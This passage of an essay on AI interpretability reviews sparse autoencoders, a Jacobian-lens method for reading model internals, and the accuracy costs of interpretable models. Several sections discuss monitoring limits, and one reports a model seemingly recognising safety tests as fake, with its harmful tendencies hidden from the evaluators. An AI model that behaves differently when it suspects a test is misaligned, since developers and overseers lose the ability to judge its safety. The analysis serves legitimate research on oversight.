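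In the example with two units, a good autoencoder would find the directions for law, French and football. But the penalty can also make it learn features that the original network doesn't use. A French legal text gives (0.5, 0.87). The autoencoder can rebuild this from the law and French features, each with a strength of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. Or it can learn a new direction, (0.5, 0.87), and use that alone for a penalty of λ. If French legal texts are common, training may favour a single "French law" feature, even if the original network always handles the two ideas separately. The penalty favours the shortest description of a network's activity, which may not match how the network works.

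Sparse autoencoders have nevertheless produced striking results. Amodei reports that Anthropic used them to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Researchers have found features for subtle ideas, such as genres of music that express discontent. Amplifying a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model keep mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

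But Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million would be at most 3% of them. A list of features also doesn't show how the network uses them. To find that out, researchers look for circuits made of features instead of single units. For example, when a Claude model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Texas activates and combines with "capital" to activate Austin. When Amodei wrote, Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions.

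### Trained features against random ones

Nobody has a list of a real network's true features, so researchers can't check an autoencoder's features against one. They have relied on indirect tests, such as how well the autoencoder rebuilds the original numbers and whether its features have recognisable meanings. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether an autoencoder could pass those tests without finding the right features.

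They began with artificial data, for which they knew the true features. They invented 3,200 feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four leading types of autoencoder, giving each the correct number of features. When every feature was equally common, one type, called TopK, found 99.9% of them. The other three found almost none (one found only 3 of the 3,200), although they still accounted for about 67% of the variation in the data.

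Some features in real models occur much more often than others, so the researchers also tried a version where some were common and many were rare. All four types accounted for about 71% of the variation. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found between 7% and 9%, almost all of them among the most common. This matters for safety because a model might use the features for a dangerous plan very rarely.

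The second experiment used real language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with three deliberately weakened versions. The first had a decoder with fixed random directions. The second had a random encoder, so chance largely determined which texts activated each feature. In the third, the decoder could learn, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

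The third version accounted for 79% of the variation, nearly as much as an ordinary autoencoder's 85%. To test whether features were recognisable, the researchers had a language model describe each one from its strongest examples, then had a second copy use the description to predict which other passages would activate it. The predictions were right 88% of the time for the third version and 90% for the ordinary one. The two also did equally well in an editing test, where researchers swap features to change a model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, without changing its answer that Parisians speak French.

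These results are less damaging to autoencoders than they first sound. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to a random starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a meaningful direction at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The similarity expected by chance is about 0.02, so the third version had a lot of freedom to learn. The versions with completely frozen parts did worse. They accounted for only 58% to 60% of the variation and scored about 0.6 in the editing test, where ordinary autoencoders scored at least 0.72.

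The test of meaning also depends on when a feature activates, which the encoder determines. Freezing the decoder doesn't randomize when features activate. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5. Trained encoders do seem to learn something that random ones lack.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried to identify properties such as the topic of a news story or the sentiment of a review from the single most useful feature. An ordinary autoencoder and one with random, frozen directions both scored 0.70 at one setting. They argue that with more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will match any given topic by luck. An auditor who finds a feature that activates on fraudulent accounts should therefore check how often random features match equally well.

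Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on autoencoders. They propose that designers of a new type of autoencoder should show that it clearly beats the random versions. They also cite earlier findings that autoencoders are sensitive to their random starting values, so two auditors who train their own on the same model could get different lists of features. Madsen and colleagues, on the other side of the wider debate, make the same complaint that a feature can help to rebuild a network's activity without being a real part of its computation, and they use it to argue for training models like Steerling instead.

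### Words that a model is ready to use

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a different way to read a model, which doesn't require an autoencoder. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they looked for internal directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later.

A language model updates its hidden state in each layer before the output layer scores the tokens. The researchers measured how a small change to the hidden state at an earlier layer affects the final hidden state, at the same position in the text and at later ones. They averaged this over 1,000 passages. For each layer, the result is a table of numbers J, and they get the word scores by calculating

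scores = W × (J × h),

after some rescaling, where h is the hidden state at that layer and W contains the output layer's weights. They call this the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a table. The averaging matters because it picks out what a direction generally disposes the model to say, whatever the current text is about. Once someone has calculated J, reading a layer takes a single multiplication.

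In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". None of these words appeared in the model's output. In another experiment, they asked the model to think of a sport, and the lens showed "soccer" just before the model said it. When they swapped the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model said "rugby".

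These directions account for a small part of the model's activity but have a large effect on what it can report. The researchers split Sonnet 4.5's representation of a concept into a part that the lens can read and a remainder. The readable part accounted for only about 6% to 7% of the variance. They then used each part, adjusted to the same strength, to try to replace the item the model had thought of with a new one. The readable part moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

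With the strongest readable directions removed, the model could still judge the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage. But its translations, summaries and sonnets became much worse, and in the strongest version of the test, its accuracy fell close to zero on questions that take several reasoning steps it doesn't write out. Gurnee and colleagues compare the readable directions to a global workspace, which in one theory of the human brain makes a little of the brain's information available to many processes at once.

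Neuroscientists who developed that theory call the discovery an important step towards interpretability, apart from any connection with consciousness (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also reproduced some of the findings on a model with public weights. His result is more significant because Anthropic invited the commentary and its researchers were studying the company's own model.

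### What the lens leaves out

The lens shows at most part of what a model is doing. About 25 of its directions are active at a time, and they never account for more than 10% of the variance in a layer. Much of the rest seems to be grammar and bookkeeping, so this doesn't mean that 90% of the model's reasoning is hidden. But the model can use information that the lens doesn't show. For example, Claude uses a count of the characters in a line to determine when to start a new one, and this count doesn't appear in the lens unless someone asks about it.

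Gurnee and colleagues conclude that a harmful habit might become as automatic as counting characters if training reinforced it often enough, and that the lens could then miss it. They consider the lens a useful addition to other methods for monitoring a model, but are not comfortable claiming it is sufficient.

The lens also works with single tokens, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, appears as two separate words. A plan that has no one-word name may not show up clearly. The lens gives a list of words without grammar. A reader can guess how "spider", "legs" and "eight" fit together, but "customer", "deceive" and "manager" could fit together in several ways. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether these are noise or something they failed to recognise.

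They also can't explain what causes a concept to enter the readable set, or say in advance which tasks will use it. The lens shows almost nothing meaningful in roughly the first third of the layers. The model may not yet have formed any concepts there, or it may represent them in a way the lens can't read.

The lens gave some support to Amodei's worry about tests. During safety evaluations, it sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers removed the directions for those words, the model could show harmful tendencies that were hidden in its original answers. A developer who saw only those answers would have thought the model safer than it was.

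### Amodei's forecast for 2027

In his essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His own forecast was more cautious. He would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. If these forecasts are right, powerful systems will arrive several years before the means of checking them, which is why his essay stresses urgency. He wanted controls on chip exports to China partly because a lead of one or two years might give interpretability researchers time to catch up.

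As of October 2026, Anthropic's goal looks doubtful. The Jacobian lens is real progress and takes little enough compute to use on large numbers of conversations. But its inventors don't claim it is enough for monitoring, and Korznikov and colleagues showed that the usual tests can't establish whether an autoencoder has found the right features. The goal is also hard to measure, because knowing whether a method detects most of a model's problems requires knowing how many there are. Researchers can count the problems they plant in a model, but not the ones that training produced by accident. Anthropic may have until the end of 2027 to meet the goal, but the longer forecast seems much more realistic.

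Amodei is also more optimistic than the phrase "needs breakthroughs" suggests. He writes that several recent breakthroughs have put the field on the right track and that he can see a realistic path to the goal, though the remaining work is "Herculean". Capps similarly thought the breakthroughs for his own kind of system had already happened. Amodei still opposed any law requiring companies to examine their models this way, because the practice was so new that nobody would know what to demand.

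### All of the network, or enough of it

People who accept the argument disagree about how much of a network anyone needs to understand. The most ambitious aim is to reverse-engineer all of it. Amodei describes Anthropic's long-term ambition as the equivalent of a precise MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model. Supporters want a complete account because only that could rule out a problem such as deception. A researcher who finds no sign of deception in part of a network can't be sure there is none in the rest.

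How much this matters depends on how many features a problem involves. Suppose researchers have identified 3% of a model's features. If a harmful tendency involves just one feature, they have a 3% chance of having found it. If it involves 50, and each is equally likely to be among those identified, the chance of having found at least one is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. Partial knowledge could therefore be more useful than it sounds. But the experiment with artificial data suggests that autoencoders mostly find common features, so the chance may be much lower for a tendency that rarely appears. Researchers would also have to recognise that a feature they had found was related to the harmful tendency.

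Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind have chosen the more modest aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes their team's move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now start from a specific safety problem, try the simplest method that might help, and measure success on test tasks. If reading a model's written reasoning solves the problem, they see no need for a more elaborate method. Nanda had helped to develop sparse autoencoders and the standard tests for them, so he was partly giving up on his own programme.

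Much research takes this approach. Zhang and colleagues surveyed more than 200 papers and organised the field around a practical sequence. Without needing to understand the rest of the network, researchers locate the part of a model responsible for a behaviour, then steer it by strengthening or weakening that part to improve the model's safety, abilities or efficiency.

One objection is that a method can help developers without giving anyone assurance. A tool that makes a model refuse more dangerous requests is worth having, but a regulator wants to know how the model will behave in situations nobody has tried. Test tasks are also a weaker guide when the concern is deception, because researchers know the right answer in the test but not for a new model. Nanda's group could reply that a complete account isn't available, so the practical choice is between partial evidence and none. Amodei partly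 agrees, writing that success is "not an all-or-nothing matter" and that every advance makes it easier to find problems.

This weakens the fourth step of the argument. If partial knowledge can justify partial confidence, then some assurance is available for today's models. Someone still has to decide how much assurance is enough to release a model, and Amodei thinks it would be "basically unacceptable" to be totally ignorant of how the most powerful systems work.

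### Whether a short explanation exists

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott doubt that the ambitious version can succeed. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025), they argued that large networks are complex systems whose behaviour doesn't reduce to a few simple mechanisms. A model can take up a terabyte, and an explanation a person could absorb would have to be many millions of times smaller. They see no reason to think so much compression is possible without losing what matters. They would rather study a network from the top down, by finding large-scale patterns that correspond to ideas such as honesty and learning to control those patterns.

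Their doubt is understandable. Someone reading at a pace of ten million Cyc statements in ninety years would need about 9,000 years to read the names of a billion features, and would still not know how the features affect one another.

One reply is that nobody needs to understand the whole explanation at once. No engineer knows every line of a large operating system, but engineers still find faults in it because each question concerns a small part of the code. This comparison works only if networks have parts that a person can study separately, as modular code does, but superposition mixes thousands of features in the same units. A circuit like the one that leads from Dallas to Austin suggests that some questions have short answers, but it doesn't show that the important ones do.

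Amodei's colleagues also reply that AI systems could do the reading. They already use language models to name features and are trying to automate the search for circuits. This would solve the problem of time. But, as with Segerie and Gédéon's plan for reviewing code, people would have to trust one model's account of another's work, and a summary would still leave out almost everything.

Results from the Jacobian lens partly support both sides. Dehaene and colleagues note that its 25 or so active words usually amount to only a handful of coherent ideas. So some of what Claude does when it reasons silently through a problem can be described briefly, which someone who thought networks hopelessly complex might not have expected. But the lens looks for large-scale patterns and ignores the mechanisms that produce them, which is the kind of approach Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. The description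 also leaves out much of the model's routine processing.

If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, researchers may never be able to fully explain frontier models, so it is a mistake to say that assurance must wait until they can. Requiring a full explanation would in effect ban these models. Regulators would otherwise have to decide what other evidence to accept, as medical regulators did with aspirin, and allow for the possibility that a model can recognise a test.

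## What transparency costs in accuracy and capability

A regulator has to weigh indirect evidence about an opaque system only if no interpretable system can do the same work. Rudin thinks an interpretable system nearly always can for loan and bail decisions, but many people who build models assume that interpretable ones are less accurate. Researchers can test this by comparing both kinds of model on the same task, and the results differ for tables, images and text.

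### A competition to predict bad loans

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a public competition to predict which loan applicants would default. INFORMS recounts that entrants were supposed to build a black box and then explain it, because the organisers assumed no interpretable model could be as accurate. Rudin's team at Duke instead entered a model that needed no separate explanation. It calculates ten subscores from an applicant's credit history and combines them into one risk score.

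Rudin, in *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, gives these results for data on about 10,000 applicants, with 23 facts about each:

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Duke: ten subscores and a final score | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Best black box for accuracy (boosted trees) | 73% | |
| Best black box for AUC (two-layer neural network) | | 0.80 |
| IBM: six questions | 71.8% | 0.62 |

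Boosted trees are large collections of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. As with the seizure score, the AUC measures how well a model ranks people by risk, and random guessing would give 0.5.

Duke's model leads in accuracy by eight applicants in a thousand. Even if the team had tested it on all 10,000 people, the margin of error would be about nine in a thousand either way, so the result is a tie. That is enough to support Rudin's argument, but the figures come from her own team's slides. Also, 10,000 records is a small dataset for a lender, and small datasets favour simple models.

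IBM's entry, which won first prize, shows that simplicity can reduce performance. With its six questions, it was two points less accurate than Duke's model and far worse at ranking applicants by risk. That might be acceptable to a bank that only wants a yes or no, but probably not to one that sets interest rates by risk.

### Additive models on 300 tables

Measuring how often readable models match the accuracy of other models takes more than one competition. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested an additive model on TALENT, a public collection of 300 datasets with published results for about 30 other methods. Their model ranked 11th of 29 at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at sorting cases into categories. They did not tune its settings for each dataset, so tuning might improve its results.

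These ranks don't measure how much accuracy a user would lose by choosing the additive model over the winner. Dimitriadis and colleagues also compared every method with an ordinary neural network. On average, their model did slightly better than the network, and they describe the spread of its results as comparable to that of the leading methods, which include the boosted-tree programs XGBoost and LightGBM. They also summarise an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues on 20 datasets, in which seven kinds of additive model were competitive with five black boxes. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), a paper on improving one popular additive model, reports that this model is also competitive with black boxes, based on a benchmark from the software's own documentation.

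The additive model gave up some readability for accuracy. A version with only curves was less accurate, so the researchers added a chart for every pair of inputs. A model with k inputs then has k curves and k(k − 1)/2 charts. For the 23 inputs in the FICO data, a loan officer would have to read 23 curves and 253 charts. Bruce Hoadley had found that combining inputs didn't improve his credit scorecard, but pairs did help on these datasets. Combinations of three inputs brought no significant improvement in early trials.

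The ranking also doesn't support every kind of readable model equally. An additive model with hundreds of charts is much more flexible than a decision tree with eight leaves, so its success is weak evidence of how the tree would perform.

### The bar moves

Since 2025, tabular foundation models, a new kind of black box, have become serious rivals to boosted trees. Developers train these neural networks in advance on a huge number of tables. A user can then supply a new table with some outcomes missing, and the model fills them in without further training. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that one such model, TabPFN, had an average score of 0.854 over 49 classification datasets, against 0.828 for XGBoost, which uses boosted trees. The difference was 0.026, with an interval from 0.010 to 0.047. TabPFN also stayed ahead on average when the researchers corrupted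 or distorted the data in eight ways, though in one case the lead could have been chance.

The advantage depends on the task. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (2026) used 54 datasets to predict the time until an event, such as a patient's death. In one setup, the foundation model MITRA ranked people by when the event would happen more accurately than XGBoost on 69% of the datasets, but TabPFN did so on only 41%.

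An average gap also doesn't show how the losses are spread across datasets. An average of 0.026 over 49 datasets could mean a gap of 0.026 on every one, which a regulator could perhaps ignore. It could also mean no gap on 40 datasets and a gap of about 0.14 on the other nine. Most users would then lose nothing by choosing the weaker model, but a few would lose a great deal, so each lender or hospital would need to run the comparison on its own records.

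The additive model roughly matches boosted trees on one collection of datasets, and TabPFN beats boosted trees on another. These results don't establish how far the additive model trails TabPFN, because the studies use different datasets and different scores. Still, Rudin's rule depends on whether an interpretable model is as accurate as the best black box, and the best black box seems to have improved. A lender could now cite TabPFN as a reason to be exempt from the rule, and someone would have to check whether an interpretable model could match it on that lender's data.

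Foundation models may help with this. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a network that takes a table and produces the curves of an additive model in a single step. Nobody can follow how the network chose the curves, but a loan officer doesn't need to, because the loan decision depends only on the curves. Similarly, a court can use the three-rule arrest model without following the algorithm that selected the rules.

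TabR, a method related to Capps's approach of deciding from similar past cases, also places near the top of the TALENT rankings. It finds the nearest past cases and uses them in its prediction, but a neural network first converts each record into a list of numbers, and TabR measures the distances between those lists. Jane Doe could see which borrowers she was compared with, but not why they counted as similar. TabR's high ranking is therefore weak evidence that a system with a readable measure of distance would do as well.

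### Gaps in the data and errors at the keyboard

Benchmarks usually test a model on cases much like the ones it learned from. Dimitriadis and colleagues also tested what happens when a whole region of cases is missing from the training data, for example, if a lender had records for everyone except people in their forties with middling incomes. They used a search program to look for the regions where a simple model's predictions would fail most badly. They then trained their additive model and LightGBM on all the cases outside those regions and tested them on the cases inside.

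The damage was measured as the drop in R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model accounts for. R² falls below zero if the model does worse than always guessing the average. The additive model lost less than LightGBM on 18 of the 22 datasets. It lost 0.25 less on average, but two datasets account for most of that, and the median difference was 0.12. The additive model's smooth curves continue a trend across a gap in the data, where LightGBM's trees tend to give flat predictions.

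The test may have favoured the additive model a little. For most of the datasets, the search program looked for regions where a nearest-neighbour model predicts poorly, and that model also makes flat predictions across gaps in the data. The researchers chose this method because they thought it would bias the comparison least. All 22 datasets had only numerical inputs and outcomes, so the result may not extend to yes-or-no decisions such as whether to grant bail.

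Models with fewer inputs are also less exposed to data-entry errors. Rudin points out that someone has to enter 137 factors by hand for each COMPAS survey, and she cites the case of Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. If 1% of entries are wrong, the chance of at least one error on a form is about 75% (1 − 0.99¹³⁷). At the same error rate, a model with five inputs would have an error on about 5% of forms, and the defendant could check all five inputs. Accuracy measured on a clean dataset does not reflect this advantage.

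In one of Rudin's early projects, the readable models were more accurate. According to INFORMS, she worked on models that chose which manholes to repair in New York City's underground power grid. The first models were black boxes with promising accuracy, but the engineers couldn't understand their recommendations or find out what had gone wrong when a recommendation looked odd. After the team switched to interpretable models, engineers could spot mistakes, and accuracy improved.

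### Pictures that resemble other pictures

For images, the comparison is between two neural networks, since nobody has found a points table that works on pixels. ProtoPNet, a design from Rudin's group, is the network behind her example of identifying a bird by comparing parts of it with parts of typical birds. It works in four steps:

1. An ordinary image network turns each patch of the photograph into a list of numbers.
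2. The network compares each patch with a set of learned prototypes, such as the crest of one cardinal in a training photograph. If d is the distance between the two lists of numbers, the similarity is log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
3. For each prototype, it keeps the similarity of the best-matching patch.
4. It multiplies each of these similarities by a weight and adds them up to get a score for each species.

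If ε is 0.0001, a patch with a squared distance of 0.1 from the cardinal's crest has a similarity of 2.4, and one with a squared distance of 2 has a similarity of 0.4. A user can see the patch, the crest it matched and how many points the match added to the score. Because the score is a sum of these points, the user can also work out what it would be without the crest.

The first step is the weak point, because the network measures distance between lists of numbers that an opaque network produced. It may place two patches close together because they share a background texture or a trace of image compression, while a person looking at them sees two crests. The picture would then mislead the person about why the network matched the patches. Critics of prototype models therefore object that "this looks like that" may be true for the network but false for the person, or true for each in a different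 way. An auditor could test a match by changing only the crest's colour or only its shape and checking how much the similarity falls.

The Duke group has taken this approach to mammograms. One of its models compares a mass in the breast with prototypes, predicts what kind of margin the mass has, and then uses the margin to predict whether the mass is malignant. Radiologists already look at margins, so they can disagree with the model at the step where it went wrong.

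A second project examined another team's widely used black-box model, which predicts breast cancer risk years in advance. The researchers found that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breasts, which INFORMS says nobody had previously recognised as a predictor. They replaced opaque components with an explicit comparison of the two sides, and the simpler model "performed nearly as well". Doctors can see where the two sides differ and decide whether to believe the prediction.

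Under Rudin's rule, though, a hospital could keep a black box if the interpretable model only nearly matched its accuracy, and in a screening programme even a small difference can mean missed cancers. Rudin has also claimed that interpretable networks can match black boxes in computer vision. The mammography result supports a weaker claim, that an interpretable model can come close and that building one can show doctors something that was hidden in the black box.

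Comparisons in medical imaging are also easy to distort. Rudin warns that adding obvious cases to a test inflates a model's performance. It also shrinks the gaps between models. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 difficult scans right and another gets 50. If both also get 891 of 900 easy scans right, their overall accuracies are 95.1% and 94.1%, so a gap of ten percentage points on the difficult scans shrinks to one point overall.

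### An interpretable language model against its peers

For language, the best evidence comes from Steerling-8B, whose concept module splits each word's score into contributions from named and unnamed concepts. Madsen and colleagues compared it with open models of similar size on seven standard tests, two of them in mathematics, and did a similar comparison of versions trained to follow instructions on six tests. The middle column below excludes the two mathematics tests from the first comparison.

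| Model | Seven tests | Without mathematics | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 61.8 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 64.0 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 64.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 71.1 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 70.4 | |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 66.1 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 76.9 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues say that Steerling scores within about 10% of its peers' average, although the peers used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The 10% figure holds for the seven tests, where the six peers average 57.8. But most people would use the model after instruction training, and there Steerling scores 26% below the five peers' average of 45.4.

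Steerling beats the two weakest peers only because of its mathematics scores, and without them it comes last. Guide Labs found that the model did poorly at mathematics after pretraining, so it added a lot of mathematical text during mid-training, which raised the model's score on school word problems from 14% to 44%. The peers' scores come from several reports, and OLMo 2's score on one set of science questions is so far above the others that its developers may have run the test differently.

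Some of Steerling's weakness comes from a training mistake, not from its use of concepts. The model learned by filling in hidden words, and late in pretraining Guide Labs hid so many that little context was left. Its score ended at 29.8% on MMLU, a broad four-option test of knowledge where guessing gives 25%. The score rose to 41.6% in a short follow-up run that hid fewer words, while a run that kept hiding as many scored 28.0%. A company with more money would have made fewer such mistakes or restarted the training.

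Teaching the model to respond to steering, which is one part of making it transparent, barely affected its performance. Two mid-training runs that differed only in this had nearly the same scores on five tests, some a little higher and some a little lower.

### Is the cost a fixed offset?

Comparing Steerling with other companies' models can't isolate the cost of transparency, because the data, the budget and the method all differ. Madsen and colleagues therefore trained small models in pairs, with and without the concept module, on the same data. They did this for ordinary models that predict the next word and for models like Steerling that fill in hidden ones. They measured loss, the average of −log(probability given to the right word), so a lower loss means better predictions. Loss usually falls with computation C roughly as

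L = a × C^(−α),

where a and α are constants that researchers estimate from small models. A larger α means that the model improves faster.

The paper concluded that the concept module imposes "a small per-backbone offset on compute-optimal scaling, not a scaling tax", meaning that the penalty doesn't grow as models get bigger. This is the paper's most important claim for anyone who hopes to make frontier models interpretable, but the evidence for it is thin.

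First, the range of computation is narrow. The abstract describes it as three orders of magnitude, or a factor of a thousand, but the small models with concepts used between 10¹⁹ and 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 31. Those without concepts stopped at 10²⁰, so the two kinds can be compared directly only over a factor of about ten. Steerling itself used 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times as many as the next largest model with concepts, and has no counterpart without concepts.

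Second, the "offset" they report is a change in α, not a constant gap. Adding concepts raised α from 0.060 to 0.070 for ordinary models and from 0.053 to 0.072 for the other kind. Madsen and colleagues don't believe the implication that interpretable models improve faster than opaque ones and would eventually overtake them. In their smallest model, the concept module accounts for about 89% of the weights, which makes small interpretable models unusually bad and exaggerates how fast they improve. This distortion also makes it hard to tell how the gap changes at larger sizes.

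Extrapolating from the small models gave a predicted loss of 2.61 for Steerling, fairly close to the actual 2.72. On a typical word, Steerling gave the right word about 10% less probability than predicted. This shows that developers can forecast how an interpretable model will improve, but not how much better an opaque model with the same budget would have been.

If the list of concepts stays the same, the module should take up a smaller share of larger models, because it grows more slowly than the rest of the network. Its share would fall from 4% of the weights in Steerling to less than 1% in a frontier model. But Guide Labs wants libraries with millions of concepts. Steerling stores two lists of 4,096 numbers for each named concept, so a million named concepts would take about 8.2 billion weights, as many as the whole model has now. The company already compresses its unnamed concepts and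 could probably compress the named ones too, with some loss of precision.

### The price of removing connections

Weight-sparse training, which OpenAI used to get circuits that people can follow step by step, takes a lot of compute. If each of 1,000 units keeps only five of its 1,000 incoming connections, the layer uses 5,000 of a million possible weights. Ordinary AI chips are built to multiply full tables of numbers, so unless the software can skip the zeros, the chip does 200 multiplications for each nonzero weight. A sparse network is also less capable than an ordinary one of the same size, so it has to be larger to match it.

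Only part of this inefficiency looks permanent. Better chips or software could eliminate much of the computation wasted on zeros. But sparse networks may still need extra units, because sparse training discourages superposition, which lets ordinary networks represent many features with far fewer units.

### The distance to frontier models

Steerling's table includes no frontier models, and most of its tests are too easy to separate the frontier models of late 2026 from one another. Frontier developers report results on long programming tasks and research mathematics, for which Guide Labs gives no scores. Steerling's 51.6 cannot be meaningfully compared with a frontier model's score on one of those tests.

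GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, is the closest thing to a shared test. Steerling scored 29.5% after instruction training, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, and opaque models of similar size scored between 26.6% and 36.4%. Frontier models now answer most questions of this kind correctly, usually on a harder selection and with time to reason at length. The opaque models of Steerling's size trail them by nearly as much as Steerling does, so size, data and training account for much more of the gap than transparency does.

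No interpretable language model can do a frontier model's work today, so a company that needs that work has to use an opaque one. The available scores don't show whether anyone could build an interpretable frontier model by spending more.

### A permanent cost or a smaller budget

The closest thing to evidence that transparency will always weaken models is that Guide Labs' smaller model lost capability without the residual. But the company tried this with only one library and one model size, and a better library might cover more of what the residual carries. Still, some of the information in a language model may not fit any list of named ideas, in which case a fully transparent model would always be weaker.

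A constant percentage gap in loss can still take much more computation to close. If an opaque model has α = 0.060, the value for the ordinary models above, an interpretable model whose loss is always 2% higher needs 1.02^(1/0.060), or about 1.4, times the computation to match it. If its loss is always 10% higher, it needs about 4.9 times the computation. A rich company could pay for either, but it would be less willing to pay for the second if its competitors didn't have to, which would be a problem more for regulators than for scientists.

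Researchers could settle the matter by training pairs of models that differ only in whether they are interpretable, at several much larger sizes, and measuring how much more computation the interpretable model needs to match the other. If it needs 1.4 times as much at Steerling's size and still 1.4 times as much with a hundred times the training computation, the overhead is a fixed proportion and today's gap mostly reflects lower spending. If the ratio rises from 1.4 to 2 to 4, the overhead grows with capability, and money alone won't make frontier models interpretable with this design.

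The pairs would also have to keep the same level of transparency as they grew. Otherwise a developer could keep the gap in accuracy and capability small by letting more of each score come from the residual and the unnamed concepts. The developer should fix in advance the share of each score that must come from named concepts, and compare the models in each pair on long chains of reasoning as well as on loss.

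The first step, pretraining an opaque model that otherwise matches Steerling, wouldn't take a frontier budget. Steerling's pretraining used 320 chips for about three weeks, or roughly 161,000 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, pretraining the opaque model would cost around $320,000.

The equivalent test for tables would be even cheaper. Someone could run additive models, sparse trees and the newest foundation models on the same few hundred datasets, limit how many curves and charts a readable model may use, and publish the accuracy gap for each dataset instead of a ranking. If several teams tried and failed to close the gap on some datasets, a lender or a hospital could fairly claim to need a black box for the decisions those datasets cover.

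## What separates an engineering problem from a research problem

The $320,000 figure for pretraining an opaque twin of Steerling is only a rough estimate, but anyone can make it because Guide Labs has already trained a very similar model and published how many chips it used. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for building a tool that reliably detects deception in frontier models. Such a tool might take three years or thirty to develop, or it might be impossible.

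Engineering feasibility is whether known methods can meet a stated requirement, given money and time, while research feasibility is whether anyone can find a method that doesn't exist yet. The claim that transparent AI is "available today" is about engineering feasibility, and people who say that transparency needs breakthroughs reject it. Engineers in other industries must answer the same question before they put a new part in a rocket or a chemical plant, and three of their practices help answer it for AI.

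### Nine levels of readiness

NASA rates how mature a technology is on a scale from 1 to 9. NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived the scale in 1974 with seven levels, and the agency adopted the present nine in the 1990s. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, a technology reaches level 1 when someone has reported its basic principles, and level 3 when a laboratory has shown that its critical function works. At level 6, prototype software handles realistic problems at full scale, and engineering feasibility is "fully demonstrated." Level 9 is for systems that have worked on an actual mission.

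From level 4 to level 8, the team has to predict how well the system will do and document that test results agree, so an impressive demonstration isn't enough to move up. By that standard, an AI model can be mature in one respect and immature in another. Guide Labs can forecast with fair accuracy how well a model like Steerling will predict text. It can't yet forecast how cleanly the named and unnamed concepts will stay separate, because its two formulas for this gave very different answers and neither was close.

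The seizure score 2HELPS2B belongs near the top of the scale, since its predicted risks held up on 2,111 new patients. The circuits in OpenAI's sparse models are probably around level 3. But the scale doesn't show whether the remaining steps are possible. Two technologies can both be at level 3 even if one needs only a bigger budget and the other will never work outside the laboratory.

### Proven in use

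IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that prevent accidents, such as a controller that shuts down an overheating plant. It gives each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. *Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”* (Ladkin, 2013) gives the limits as less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours of operation for SIL 1, one in a million hours for SIL 2, and one in 100 million hours for SIL 4.

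Manufacturers usually meet the standard by following its rules for development. If they built a part some other way, they can argue that it is "proven in use". The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) lists the minimum evidence. The user needs a formal system for collecting failure data that separates dangerous failures from safe ones, a record of hours in use, evidence that the new application is clearly comparable with the old one, and a history of changes to the part's built-in software.

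The number of hours follows from a short calculation. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be confident at level C that the true rate is no higher than λ, the user needs a failure-free record of

T = −ln(1 − C) / λ.

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below λ per hour takes about 3/λ hours of operation without a failure. SIL 2 covers failure rates from one in ten million to one in a million per hour, so it takes 3 million hours at the lenient end and 30 million at the strict end. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* derives the larger figure, which would take a single device more than 3,000 years, or 10,000 devices about four months.

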